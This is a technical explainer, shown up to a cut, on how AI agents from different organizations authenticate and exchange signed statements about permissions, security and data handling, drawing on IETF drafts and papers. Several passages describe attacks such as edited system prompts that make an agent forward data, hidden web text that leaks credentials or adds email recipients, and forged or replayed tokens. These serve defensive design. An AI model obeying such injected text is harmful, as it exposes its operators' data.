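# How AI agents prove their permissions, security and data handling to each other before they interact

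## What the two agents need to know about each other

In mutual attestation, two AI agents run by different organizations exchange signed statements about themselves before they start working together. An AI agent here is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and acts on the output through tools, such as a database query or a message to another program. Each signed statement is called an attestation, and another party can check it. The attestations cover what each agent may do, how its operator has secured it, and what the operator will do with any data the agent receives.

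The problem hardly arises when one organization owns both agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. At one end, a single organization governs every agent. In the middle, several organizations agree on shared rules. At the far end, agents meet over public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole, and some failures arise between the agents, where no single organization's controls reach.

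The running example from here on comes from *Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026). An organization at research.org runs an agent that summarizes academic research, and another at publisher.com runs an agent that answers requests for datasets. The two organizations have no contract and have never exchanged keys. The research agent (the initiator) opens the exchange by asking to read data for ten minutes. The publisher's agent (the responder) offers to let it read and list public datasets only, with at most 300 requests a minute, no calls to outside services, a ceiling of 30 cents, and no data kept afterwards. Publisher.com will find the last term the hardest to check.

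Publisher.com's main risk is that it cannot take back data it has sent. The caller might be an impostor, or it might be research.org's real agent acting without authority from anyone there. It might also be the real agent with real authority, but running on instructions that an attacker has edited so that it forwards everything it reads. Research.org takes risks too, though people discuss them less. Its opening message can reveal what it is working on and for whom, so Somoza advises operators to treat these messages as sensitive. Its language model will also process whatever comes back, including false data or text written to hijack the model.

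### What proving a name involves

Checking that the caller really belongs to research.org is the part of the job with the oldest tools, and everything else reuses them.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice in these schemes, produces 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. A hash can therefore identify an agent's system prompt (the standing instructions its operator gives the model) without disclosing it, although anyone who guesses the exact text can confirm the guess.

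A public-key signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that the owner keeps secret and a public one that the owner shares. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. This check doesn't establish who the holder is, so an authority signs a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular name.

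Web browsers connect to "https" addresses using a protocol called TLS, in which the server presents its certificate, proves that it holds the matching private key, and sets up an encrypted channel. In mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the key, so each end learns the other's name. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call mutual TLS the most common way for agents to authenticate at the connection level. They also point out that proxies, gateways and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and open another, and the name proved on the first may not be passed on to the second.

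A signed token avoids this problem because the proof is inside the message. A JSON Web Signature (JWS) combines structured text with a signature and the name of the algorithm used to sign it. A JSON Web Token (JWT), usually in that format, carries claims about who issued it, who it is for and when it expires. A token can also be verified after the connection closes. Somoza requires a signature on an organization's published list of agents, even when the list arrives over TLS, so that an auditor can still verify it long afterwards.

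An eavesdropper who copies a token can send it again. One defence is a nonce, a random value used only once. Publisher.com sends a fresh nonce and accepts only a signed reply that contains it, so a copy of an earlier reply fails.

If all of this works, Publisher.com knows little more than that the other party controls a key belonging to research.org. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a TLS certificate ties a key to a domain name. The certificate doesn't show who built the agent, what code is running, or who authorized the deployment. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes the case that should worry a builder most. Someone can swap the agent's model or rewrite its system prompt without changing its key or certificate, so every identity check still passes.

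### Promises, grants and measurements

Publisher.com still needs to know about the agent's permissions, security posture and data handling. Permissions are what the agent may do and within what limits. Security posture is the state of the agent's defences and configuration, which covers its code, model, system prompt, tools, guardrails and host machine. Data handling is where, for how long and for what purpose the operator will keep or use the data the agent receives.

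What backs a statement matters more than its subject. A *promise* is an operator's own statement about its intentions or its system. A *grant* is a permission or approval from someone with the authority to give it. A *measurement* is a reading of a running system by a component that the system cannot control. All three can carry the same kind of signature, which proves only who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If research.org signs "we keep nothing after the session", publisher.com can later prove that research.org made that commitment, but the signature doesn't show whether research.org deleted anything.

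| | Promise | Grant | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Research.org declares that its agent will only read | A department at research.org authorizes the agent to request datasets until August | A gateway records which requests the agent made, after the fact |
| Security posture | Research.org names the model it uses | Research.org's certificate authority signs the approved model, tools and prompt hash | A processor signs a hash of the program it has loaded |
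| Data handling | Research.org states that it retains nothing | The owner of the data licenses one use of it | A processor signs a hash of the program that handles the data, which leaves open whether a copy went elsewhere |

The access in the first row requires a grant from each side. Research.org can authorize its own agent to request datasets, but it cannot grant access to publisher.com's collection. A design that checks only one of the two grants has a security gap.

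The usual mistake in the second row is to treat approval of a version as proof that it is running. Agent OS's *Inter-Agent Trust Protocol (IATP)*, an open-source package, has agents exchange hashes of their code and configuration, signed by a central "control plane". In the documented example, the developer passes the two hashes to a function as text, and a trusted key signs them with a signature valid for 24 hours. This records which version somebody approved, but someone still has to check that the same version is running, even though the documentation describes the exchange as proof that agents run verified code. In Nguyen and Husain's design, the caller's certificate authority signs the approved configuration, each request carries a signed report of what is running now, and the receiving organization compares the two.

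The third row, data handling, is the weakest, and the designs reflect this. Somoza puts willingness, authority and running software in three separate documents, reasoning that each addresses a different question, and adds a receipt for what the two sides agreed. Data handling appears only as a few fields in the statement of willingness, such as whether any data persists and in which regions it may reside. IATP has a named "privacy contract" with a retention setting, which is tidier but still relies on the operator's word.

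Promises still have some value. Somoza concedes that nothing in the protocol stops an agent from making a financial transaction after its operator has signed a refusal to make them. But the injured party can set the signed refusal beside the record of the transaction and use it to revoke access, enforce a contract or go to court. Somoza calls this evidence, not prevention, and requires separate runtime enforcement for high-stakes uses such as payments and clinical decisions. The value of a promise then depends on whether publisher.com could find out about a breach and penalize research.org for it. It probably couldn't if research.org quietly copied a public dataset.

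### Who measures and who judges

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out an established vocabulary for measurements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, released it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document and not a standard. It defines roles and messages without fixing a protocol. Its motivating cases are close to the publisher's: a bank's system that refuses to transact with a machine in an unknown state, and a healthcare system that withholds patient records from such a machine.

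The *attester* is the system under examination. Part of it, such as a protected area of the processor, measures the rest and signs the measurements to produce the *evidence*. A *verifier* appraises the evidence against a policy and against reference values, which are the measurements expected from a system in good order. An *endorser*, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the measuring component works as it should. The verifier then issues an attestation result, which the *relying party* uses to make its own decision. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the attester, from trust, a choice the relying party makes, so the relying party can decline a system that passed every check.

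In the example, research.org's agent is the attester and publisher.com is the relying party. In a mutual exchange, each side takes both roles. In the *passport* model, research.org sends its evidence to a verifier in advance and then shows the result to any publisher that asks. In the *background-check* model, it gives the evidence to publisher.com, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the answer. The passport model saves time when the agents interact, and research.org can reuse the result, but the result becomes less current over time. A background check gives a fresher answer but may expose details of research.org's system to a party it doesn't know.

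Both routes need a verifier whose public key publisher.com already trusts. The two organizations can therefore interact without a prior arrangement with each other, but each must have decided beforehand which third parties to trust. Reference values raise a related problem. A chip maker can publish the expected hash of its firmware, but only research.org knows what its agent's system prompt should be. A match therefore shows publisher.com that research.org approved the prompt, but doesn't show that the prompt is harmless.

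These roles help separate three checks that discussions of agent security often blur. Authentication establishes which agent is at the other end, authorization determines what that agent may do, and attestation in the RATS sense shows what state the agent is in. The agent with the edited prompt fails only attestation, while an agent that is in the expected state but has no mandate from research.org fails only authorization. From here on, "attestation" has its wider meaning of any signed statement about an agent, including a promise, and "evidence" means signed measurements.

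Kasselman and colleagues make the third check part of the first. In their model, an agent's own organization assesses the agent's security posture before issuing it a credential, a short-lived proof of identity. The model doesn't require a particular assessment method or evidence format, and including evidence in the credential is optional. This is reasonable within one company, but between organizations, publisher.com may learn that research.org was satisfied with its agent's posture without learning what evidence it relied on.

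### The schemes and their standing

No common standard covers the whole exchange. Nguyen and Husain report finding no design that combined checkable identity, trust between organizations, attestation of model and prompt, permission checks and a tamper-evident record, so they built one. Another draft framework at the IETF is also based on the view that deployments lack an interoperable baseline for agent identity, delegation and revocation. People disagree about how to fix this. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which explains the thinking behind Kasselman and colleagues' draft, says "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." On that view, OAuth, the common web standard for delegated access, and related standards already provide most of what is needed, and each new protocol adds to the confusion.

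The following sections draw on half a dozen schemes, of very unequal maturity.

**Agent Trust Negotiation (ATN)** covers most of the exchange, from permissions to a final receipt. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months. Somoza posted it on 29 May 2026 as an individual, not through a working group, and it expired on 30 November 2026 with no known successor. Somoza describes the existing prototype as neither production-ready nor security-audited. In a blunt review of the first version on an IETF mailing list, Schwartz (2026) found it much more complicated than ordinary web server authentication, with no clear benefit. Somoza then made web addresses the default way to identify agents but kept the separate signatures.

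**AIMS**, the Agent Identity Management System, is the model in a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It has the best institutional standing of these models. The IETF's working group on workload identity (names and short-lived credentials for running programs) adopted the July 2026 version, and by September a working-group draft had replaced the original. Adoption means the working group has agreed to work on the text, which is not yet a standard.

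**InterSAGE**, from August 2026, is a four-layer design for identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability. Zou and colleagues describe their work as a positioning paper and leave proofs and performance benchmarks to later publications.

**ATI**, from November 2026, is an open-source package that Nguyen and Husain tested against attacks in a simulated federation of eight organizations. This makes it the most useful of these schemes for readers who want measured results.

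**IATP** is the package from the Agent OS project, by Imran Siddique, now at version 0.5.0. It runs as a separate program in front of an agent and filters the agent's traffic.

An **Agent Card** is a published description of what an agent can do. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced for passing tasks between agents. Zou and colleagues class these descriptions as self-declared. A signature on the card would show publisher.com who wrote the description, but not whether it is accurate.

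## Giving each agent an identity the other side can check

Publisher.com can't evaluate the research agent's claims until it knows that research.org runs the agent. Verifying a program's identity is harder than verifying a person's. A person can type a password or touch a security key, but a program starts with only the files its operator gave it, and anyone who can read those files can copy a secret stored in them.

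Many operators store one anyway, in the form of an API key, a long random string that the program sends with every request. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents. Anyone who holds the key can use it, it conveys no identity, and operators struggle to replace it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory Internet-Draft, describes a worse practice on platforms that host agents, where all the agents in an installation share one credential. This happens because staff create an agent for each channel or code repository but usually lack the authority to set up credentials with the outside services it will call. If one of research.org's agents then misbehaves, publisher.com can't tell which one and can only block them all.

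### How SPIFFE and SPIRE name a running program

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a set of open specifications for naming workloads (running programs). A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://research.org/summarizer`. Here `research.org` names the trust domain, which is the set of workloads that get their identities from one authority. The operator chooses the rest, `/summarizer`. SPIRE is the SPIFFE project's implementation of the specifications.

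SPIRE consists of a central server, which acts as the certificate authority for the trust domain, and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.) The summarizer gets its name as follows.

1. An administrator registers the SPIFFE ID with the server, together with the properties a process must have to receive it. If research.org runs its programs on Kubernetes, a common system for managing packaged software across many machines, these might be a Kubernetes account name and the hash of the approved software package.
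2. The helper starts up and proves to the server which machine it is on. A cloud machine can present a document about itself that the cloud provider has signed. A physical machine can use a key held in its security chip. The server checks the proof, gives the helper an identity of its own, and sends it the registrations that apply to that machine.
3. The summarizer starts and asks the helper for an identity over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end and looks up that process's properties.
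4. If the properties match a registration, the helper hands over a credential called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). In the X.509 form, this is a certificate that ties a fresh public key to the SPIFFE ID, along with the matching private key. The process also receives the public keys it needs to check other workloads.
5. The helper replaces the credential before it expires. By default an X.509 SVID lasts an hour, and the helper renews it about halfway through with a new key.

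Nobody had to put a secret in the summarizer's files, and anyone who copies the private key can use it for at most an hour.

Steps 2 and 3, which SPIRE's documentation calls attestation, establish only that a process with the registered properties was running on a machine the server recognized when SPIRE issued the credential. The name `summarizer` is a label and confers no permissions. The check also relies on the operating system, so an attacker with full control of the machine can make another program look like the right one. It covers only the properties somebody registered. If research.org registers just the account name, any code it deploys under that account can get the summarizer's credential. Registering the package hash as well prevents this, but the hash doesn't cover everything that determines the agent's behavior. An agent may load its system prompt from a database after it starts,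 or call a model on someone else's servers.

Publisher.com sees none of these properties in any case, only the resulting name.

### Tokens for when a proxy ends the connection

If each agent has an X.509 SVID, the two can use mutual TLS. This is the simplest arrangement and the most widely used in production. It fails if publisher.com puts a load balancer in front of its agent and the load balancer doesn't pass the verified name on to the agent.

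SPIFFE's older method is to send the JWT form of the SVID inside the message. It is a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it from a proxy or a log file can present it to the intended recipient until it expires. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group is standardizing a safer token.

*WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines two credentials. The Workload Identity Certificate is an X.509 certificate that contains exactly one workload name, and SPIFFE's X.509 SVIDs already fit the format. The Workload Identity Token (WIT) is a JWT, signed by the issuer, that contains the workload's name, its public key and an expiry time. Because the token contains the public key, a recipient can require proof that the sender holds the matching private key, and Campbell and colleagues forbid using the token without that proof. They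 also recommend lifetimes of hours, since the design relies on expiry rather than revocation.

The proof is usually a second, smaller token that the sender creates and signs for each request. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) limits its lifetime to minutes or seconds. The token contains the address of the request, a unique number, and a SHA-256 hash of the WIT, which stops anyone from pairing the proof with a different identity. Publisher.com first checks the issuer's signature on the WIT, then uses the research agent's public key from the WIT to check the signature on the proof. It also confirms that the address is its own, that the proof hasn't expired, and that the hash matches. It should reject any proof whose number it has already seen, though this protection is weaker if publisher.com runs several servers that don't share a list of used numbers.

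Publisher.com has to compare the address in the proof with its own configuration, not with the field in the web request that names the intended host. The sender fills in that field, so an attacker who has captured a proof meant for another company could write that company's name there and pass the check.

Code written to the March 2026 version of these drafts won't work with code written to the August version, so anyone building on them should note which revision they are using. In the March version, Campbell and Schwenkschuster gave the proof its own header field and let an ordinary bearer token accompany it. The August version moves the proof into the standard Authorization header, which holds only one credential, so a bearer token can't be sent there as well. The change is deliberate, because a request is only as secure as the weakest credential the recipient will accept.

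A proof token doesn't cover the body of the request, so a malicious proxy could leave both tokens intact and change which dataset the agent asked for. WIMSE's alternative is to sign the HTTP message itself, including the method and a hash of the body.

| Method | Works when a proxy ends TLS | What the proof covers | What a thief can do with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS with an X.509 certificate | No | The whole connection, as far as the proxy | Nothing without the private key |
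| JWT SVID | Yes | Nothing in the request | Make any request to the named recipient until the token expires |
| WIT with proof token | Yes | The address and any attached tokens | Send a request to the same address, with a different body, until the proof expires or the recipient spots the repeat |
| WIT with signed HTTP message | Yes | The method, the address and the body | Repeat the same request until the signature expires or the recipient spots the repeat |

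The proof token also authenticates only the caller, research.org, which relies on the TLS certificate to identify who is answering. That certificate may belong to a load balancer, so mutual authentication through proxies requires publisher.com to sign its responses as well. The signed-message option allows this.

Mutual TLS is the sensible default on an unbroken connection. The proof token suits a proxy that publisher.com runs and trusts, and signed messages suit a proxy that somebody else runs. Certificates are also more mature than WITs in the implementation list that Campbell and colleagues keep. The SPIFFE project describes its certificates as widely used and its WIT support as beta. Two other vendors have certificates in production, but one rates its WIT support as alpha and the other says its support is at the research stage.

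### Treating agents as ordinary workloads

The AIMS model combines these pieces in layers, each depending on the ones below. Kasselman and colleagues argue that an agent is a workload that happens to call a language model, so it can use the identity systems companies already run for other software. The agent first needs an identifier, a credential that proves it controls the identifier, and a way to receive and renew the credential. Authentication and authorization come next, followed by monitoring. SPIFFE and WIMSE fill the lower layers, and OAuth handles authorization. The draft points to an OpenID standard for sending security alerts when something goes wrong mid-session.

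The draft adds few rules of its own. Each agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of the identity, and every credential expires. The rule most specific to agents is that the language model must not have access to the credentials. Text hidden in a web page can cause a model to reveal anything in its context, so ordinary code outside the model should hold the key and sign the requests.

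The best argument for this approach is that parts of it already work between companies. IDPro's article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake have all shipped endpoints that accept workload credentials in place of API keys. Its author, Jeff Lombardo, also co-wrote the AIMS draft, so he has a stake in the claim, but the endpoints exist. They cover an easier case than two agents checking each other's identity, because a customer with an account tells the platform in advance which issuer to accept, and only the customer's side needs a workload credential.

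Identity checks are less well supported between agents with no existing trust relationship. In describing their message flow, Campbell and colleagues assume that both workloads hold credentials from the same trust domain, and they define no way to discover another domain's keys. AIMS sends access requests between organizations through each side's OAuth servers, which must already trust each other.

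The draft that WIMSE adopted from Kasselman and colleagues is now draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken up the subject under the same name, agent identity management systems. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) is the second post in a NIST blog series on agent identity, authentication and authorization. The post sets no binding requirements, so a builder can't yet claim conformance to a NIST standard on this subject.

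### Trusting another organization's issuer

To check the research agent's credential, publisher.com needs the public key of research.org's issuer and a way to confirm that the key belongs to research.org. If publisher.com simply fetches the key from the issuer named in the token, an attacker can pass the signature check by writing a token for `research.org/summarizer`, naming their own server as the issuer, and signing the token with the private key that matches a public key published on that server.

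To prevent this, Campbell and colleagues require each recipient to configure in advance which issuer and keys belong to each trust domain. The recipient must then check a credential only against the keys for the domain the credential names. If publisher.com pools all its partners' keys in one list, any partner can sign a credential in another's name.

The schemes differ in how publisher.com comes by that configuration.

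With SPIFFE, organizations exchange *trust bundles*. A trust bundle is a file of the public keys that a trust domain's authority uses, and each domain publishes its bundle at a fixed address. An administrator at publisher.com enters the name research.org, the address of its bundle, and the way to authenticate that address, which can be an ordinary web certificate or a first copy of the bundle delivered by hand. SPIRE then fetches updates automatically, so research.org can replace its keys without notifying anyone. The software is mature and uses the same credentials inside and outside the company, but somebody must set up every relationship. Eight organizations need 28 pairings to all recognize each other, and a hundred need 4,950.

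Carleton proposes something similar for hosted agents. A customer's administrator records one issuer at the outside service, which then finds the keys through the issuer's published metadata. The service accepts new agents from that issuer the first time they appear, without registering each one. A platform with many customers must run a separate issuer for each. Otherwise one signing key would cover all of them, and every outside service would have to tell the customers apart by reading a field in the token. If research.org rents its agent from such a platform, publisher.com is relying on the platform's signature, not research.org's. The draft's security section is still a list of things to write, and the token it defines is a bearer token.

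In Nguyen and Husain's ATI, each organization runs its own certificate authority, with no authority above it, and partners swap public keys before the first request. A certificate contains only the fields the checks use, which are the agent's identifier, its organization, its role, the issuer, the validity period and the signature. The receiving organization accepts a certificate only if the issuer is a member authority, the signature verifies, the identifier matches the key that signed the request, the dates are valid and nobody has revoked the agent. The issuer must also belong to the organization named in the certificate. This last rule, called a name constraint, limits the damage from a break-in. Someone who steals research.org's signing key can create fake agents only for research.org.

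Nguyen and Husain use the name constraint to avoid a hierarchy. Their argument is sound, because a shared root authority mostly serves to keep each member within its own namespace, and recipients can check that directly. But SPIFFE federation gives the same protection if recipients tie each bundle to one trust domain. For identity alone, ATI therefore offers a simpler certificate. The more original part of its design is the record of the agent's approved configuration, which the authority can add to the token. The testbed is also less ready for deployment than the design. All eight organizations ran in a single process. The code checked the requester's certificate when a request entered the federation, but between organizations it checked only whether the partner's access had been revoked. The expiry date was not signed, so anyone able to alter a certificate could have extended its validity.

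A decentralized identifier (DID) is created by its holder, and software can resolve it to a document listing the holder's public keys. It proves only that the holder controls a key, so the holder adds *verifiable credentials*, which are statements about the DID that other parties sign. Suppose a consortium of universities issues a credential confirming that the summarizer belongs to a member institution. Publisher.com resolves the DID, sends the agent a nonce to sign, and checks the consortium's signature on the credential. Publisher.com needs to trust the consortium but doesn't need to have heard of research.org.

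This scales better than pairings. An agent can also collect credentials from several issuers and keep its DID when it moves to another host. In Zou and colleagues' InterSAGE, for example, the company behind a tool signs a credential that allows a particular agent to use it. The credential includes that agent's DID, so another agent can't present a copy.

Decentralized identity still depends on trusted authorities, because anyone can create a DID or issue a credential, and publisher.com has to decide which issuers to accept. InterSAGE, for example, uses DIDs throughout, yet a body called the Global Agent Registry signs every agent's identity card, much as a certificate authority would. The registry can be one service, a federation or a shared ledger. Zou and colleagues are wary of requiring a ledger because an earlier design of theirs put identity on a blockchain, and transaction delays and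 fees limited where it could be used.

Exchanging trust bundles is the strongest choice for two organizations that expect to work together for years, mainly because the software exists and updates its own keys. A large group whose members meet only occasionally benefits more from credentials from a common issuer. The research agent and the publisher fit neither case, since they have never been in contact and may share no consortium, but both can use the web's certificate system. Publisher.com can fetch keys from research.org's own domain over TLS and accept them only for names in that domain. This goes beyond what Campbell and colleagues permit, and it proves only that the signer controls research.org. That may be enough for public datasets but shouldn't be for medical records.

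### Choosing what the name refers to

People don't agree on what a name like `research.org/summarizer` stands for, though all of this assumes that they do. The OAuth and WIMSE groups touched on the problem in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the discussion turned to the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. People in the field have not always separated the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. Flanagan's example is an agent that creates a subagent to do part of a task. The service at the other end might need to identify the subagent, its parent, the software or the person who started the process, but it rarely needs to identify all of them.

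Naming the software simplifies access rules. If research.org runs twenty copies of the summarizer under one SPIFFE ID, publisher.com writes one rule and never has to change it when copies come and go. But if an attacker takes over one copy, publisher.com's log shows only that "the summarizer" made the requests. Campbell and colleagues warn that a shared identifier can't distinguish copies for authorization or audit. The optional serial number in each WIT helps a little, because research.org can look up which copy received that token if it logged the number when issuing it.

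Checking only part of the name is a related mistake. A developer may accept any caller with a valid certificate from research.org's authority, but that certificate shows only that the caller belongs to research.org. The program that books research.org's meeting rooms has a valid certificate too. Publisher.com has to compare the full identifier with the one it expects, and so does research.org when it calls publisher.com.

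If the copies share a private key, the other side can't tell them apart. Campbell and colleagues require each key to belong to a single identifier, and they recommend a new key for each credential unless hardware or something similar protects the old one. They also caution recipients not to assume such protection. A valid WIT doesn't show that the key is in secure hardware or that anyone measured the program using it.

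ATI ties the identifier to the key more tightly than the others, since an agent's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its public key. Nobody can choose an identifier to match someone else's. But copies that share a key count as a single agent, and an agent that gets a new key gets a new identifier. Nguyen and Husain leave key replacement out of their design. If keys changed every half hour or so, as they do in SPIRE, any access rule based on the identifier would stop working at the next change. Publisher.com would have to base its rules on the organization and role in the certificate instead.

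None of these names changes when someone replaces the agent's model. InterSAGE tries to fix this by making the identity richer. Zou and colleagues define the Agent Identity Card as

AIC = Sign_GAR(DID ‖ K_pub ‖ S_max)

where the Global Agent Registry (GAR) signs the agent's DID, its public key and the largest set of permissions it may ever have. The card is meant to fix four things about the agent:

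- the developer who built it, whose signing key the registry has on file;
- the code package, which the registry identifies by its hash;
- the human operator, who signs in through a service such as Google or GitHub;
- the context in which it runs, such as the customer account and region.

Zou and colleagues argue that because a different party controls each of these, an attacker who takes over the operator's systems still can't pass as another developer or substitute other code. They write that each of the four has its own signature that others can verify, but the formula contains only the registry's signature. Publisher.com would therefore be relying on the registry to have checked all four properly. The registry also checks the code hash only when it issues the card, so the running version may differ from the approved one. Even an honest operator could cause this by switching to a different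 hosted model without changing the package. The card is still a better record of where an agent came from than a SPIFFE ID.

Carleton instead puts as little as possible in the identifier. It is an arbitrary string that never changes, even if someone renames the agent, and never passes to another agent. Outside services may compare it with a list but may not read meaning into its parts. Anything that can change, such as the agent's display name or team, goes in separate signed fields. This seems the better design for publisher.com. If the identifier included the model version, every upgrade would break publisher.com's access rules and split the agent's history in its logs. With a stable identifier and a separate statement of configuration, publisher.com can detect that the same agent has changed and decide whether the change matters.

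The user behind the agent is the hardest case, because identifying them can do harm. Flanagan imagines someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of those facts, but someone could combine them if the agent used the same identifier across services. Research.org has a milder version of the problem, since publishers could compare their logs to work out what it is studying. It could present a different identifier to each publisher, but it would need to keep a private record linking them for its own audits. Flanagan also points out that an agent can have authority to act without the other side knowing who gave it. Publisher.com may need to confirm that somebody at research.org approved the request, but it doesn't necessarily need that person's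 name.

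## Stating what an agent may do

Publisher.com now knows whose agent is calling, but not what that agent may do. "This agent translates papers" could mean that the agent is able to translate, that its operator is willing to let it translate, or that its principal (the person or organization it acts for) has authorized it to. An agent may meet only some of these conditions. In Somoza's sample documents, the agent's statement of willingness covers summarizing, translating and classifying, but its chain of grants covers only summarizing and translating, so it has no authority to classify papers.

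Each of the main formats carries one of these facts.

| Format | What it states | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Card | What the agent can do, in its operator's own words | The operator, if anyone |
| ATN Capability Manifest | What the agent is willing to do, and within what limits | The operator |
| ATN Delegation Chain | What the agent's principal has authorized | Each party that passes authority on |
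| InterSAGE Agent Identity Card | The most the agent may ever do | The Global Agent Registry |
| InterSAGE tool credential | That a tool's provider lets this agent use the tool | The tool's provider |

None of these methods of stating what an agent may do proves that the agent can do it. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, a proposal for naming agents by what they do, that a signed claim about an agent's capabilities doesn't show that the agent is competent, or even online.

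Publisher.com itself also has to compare the manifest with the chain of grants. Somoza defines the agreed scope as including authorization, but the draft's step-by-step rules for combining two agents' statements compare only the manifests. Code that follows those rules exactly could let the sample agent classify papers.

### One permission, field by field

A Capability Manifest is a signed list of permissions, each with a name such as `data-read`. For example, publisher.com could adopt Somoza's sample entry for `data-read`.

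| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `actions` | `read`, `list` | The operations on offer. Searching isn't one of them |
| `resources` | `dataset:public/*`, `dataset:internal/research/*` | The data they apply to. The star matches everything under that heading |
| `conditions` | 1,000 requests a minute, 9:00 to 17:00 UTC, responses up to about 10 MB, data in the US or EU | Limits that apply while the agent works |
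| `effects` | `read_only` | The agent reads data and changes nothing |
| `external_calls` | `forbidden` | The agent contacts no outside service |
| `sub_invocations` | `forbidden` | The agent passes no work to other agents |
| `persistence` | `none` | Nothing outlasts a single request |
| `resource_bounds` | 100,000 model tokens, 30 minutes, 50 cents | Ceilings that end the session if the agent exceeds them |
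| `preconditions` | TLS 1.3, and the other side's chain of grants and provenance documents | What the other party must provide first |

The manifest denies anything it doesn't list, and recipients must reject a manifest with no expiry date. The terms that publisher.com offers the research agent are a narrower version of this entry.

Several fields take their values from a short fixed list, so software can compare them without interpreting prose. Besides `read_only`, the `effects` field can be `none`, `idempotent` or `mutating`. An idempotent action has the same result whether the agent performs it once or five times, so a caller can safely repeat it after a dropped connection. Repeating a mutating action, such as a payment, may not be safe. Outside calls can be forbidden, limited to listed destinations, or unrestricted.

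The choice for `sub_invocations` deserves care because under `same_scope`, a subagent inherits the terms already agreed, and publisher.com might never learn who runs it. The alternative, `fresh_handshake_required`, requires any subagent to go through the whole exchange itself.

The entry also has no field for whether an agent is providing or receiving the data. Both organizations need a `data-read` entry in their manifests, or they have nothing in common to agree on. But a ban on outside calls matters much more for the research agent, which will receive a copy of the data, than for the agent that already has it. Whoever defines `data-read` has to settle this.

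*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) raises a broader objection to permission lists. Most permissions name an interface, such as a mail tool, but the owner cares about the consequence, such as who receives which document. The paper proposes that grants list effects instead, such as "disclose this summary to Alice". Each service would have a signed contract listing every effect each call could produce. If hidden text in a web page caused the agent to copy Bob on the email, the checkpoint would refuse the call because the contract lists "disclose to Bob" as an effect and the grant doesn't include it.

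ATN's manifest describes some consequences of an action through its fields for effects and outside calls, but it has no field for recipients. `read_only` covers only whether stored data changes, so emailing a confidential dataset to a competitor would still count as read-only. Wei and Xiong's alternative is harder to build because it depends on every contract being complete, and they admit that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee silently. They give definitions and proofs but haven't measured a deployment.

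### Pinning definitions and signing refusals

The word `data-read` could mean different things to the two organizations. Research.org might expect listing a dataset to return only its title, while publisher.com's software also returns its contributors' names. Each entry therefore has a `schema` field with the address of a formal definition and the SHA-256 hash of the definition's text. If two entries have different hashes, software must treat them as different permissions, even if their names match. Somoza is responding to a problem in OAuth, where permissions are often bare strings that each service interprets in its own way.

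A hash mismatch removes the permission, which prevents the parties from proceeding on different readings of it. Even correcting a typo in the definition changes the hash. Two strangers will match only if they already use the same definition, and Somoza's draft doesn't supply one. It proposes a public registry with seven permission names, including `data-read`, but every definition is still "TBD". If research.org and publisher.com each wrote their own definition of `data-read`, their hashes wouldn't match and the permission would be removed.

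The hash also doesn't prevent the software behind the definition from behaving differently. Wei and Xiong note that a tool's behavior can change while its published interface stays the same, and they propose that the checkpoint test each call against the contract for the tool's current version.

Manifests also contain refusals. Somoza's sample refuses all financial transactions and any writing of data to external systems. The format already denies any permission a manifest doesn't list, but an omission only means that the agent isn't offering that permission here. A refusal of all financial transactions reads as a claim about everything the agent does, so even a payment elsewhere would be a breach, and the signed refusal would be evidence of it. Somoza reasons that without refusals, agents have an incentive to advertise as much as possible and commit to nothing.

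The idea is good, but the draft doesn't fully specify it. It proposes seven standard refusal categories, including financial transactions, personal data and medical advice, but the "data write" refusal in its own sample isn't one of them. Permissions also have no category field, so implementers have to decide for themselves whether refusing `financial_transactions` rules out the `payment-init` permission, and they could decide differently.

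### Passing authority down a chain

A manifest shows what research.org's agent is willing to do. To show that somebody authorized it to do so, the agent presents a delegation chain, a sequence of signed grants that leads from the organization down to the agent. Each link lists an issuer, a subject, a scope, a validity period and an address for checking revocation. A link may keep or narrow the scope of the link above it but never widen that scope, a rule called attenuation.

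Suppose the research agent's request arrives on 27 May 2026 with this chain:

| | Upper link | Lower link |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Research.org | The research department |
| Subject | The research department | The research agent |
| Scope | `data-read`, `summarize`, `translate` | `data-read`, `summarize` |
| Valid | 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2027 | 1 May to 1 August 2026 |

Publisher.com makes the following checks:

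1. Each signature matches the issuer's published key.
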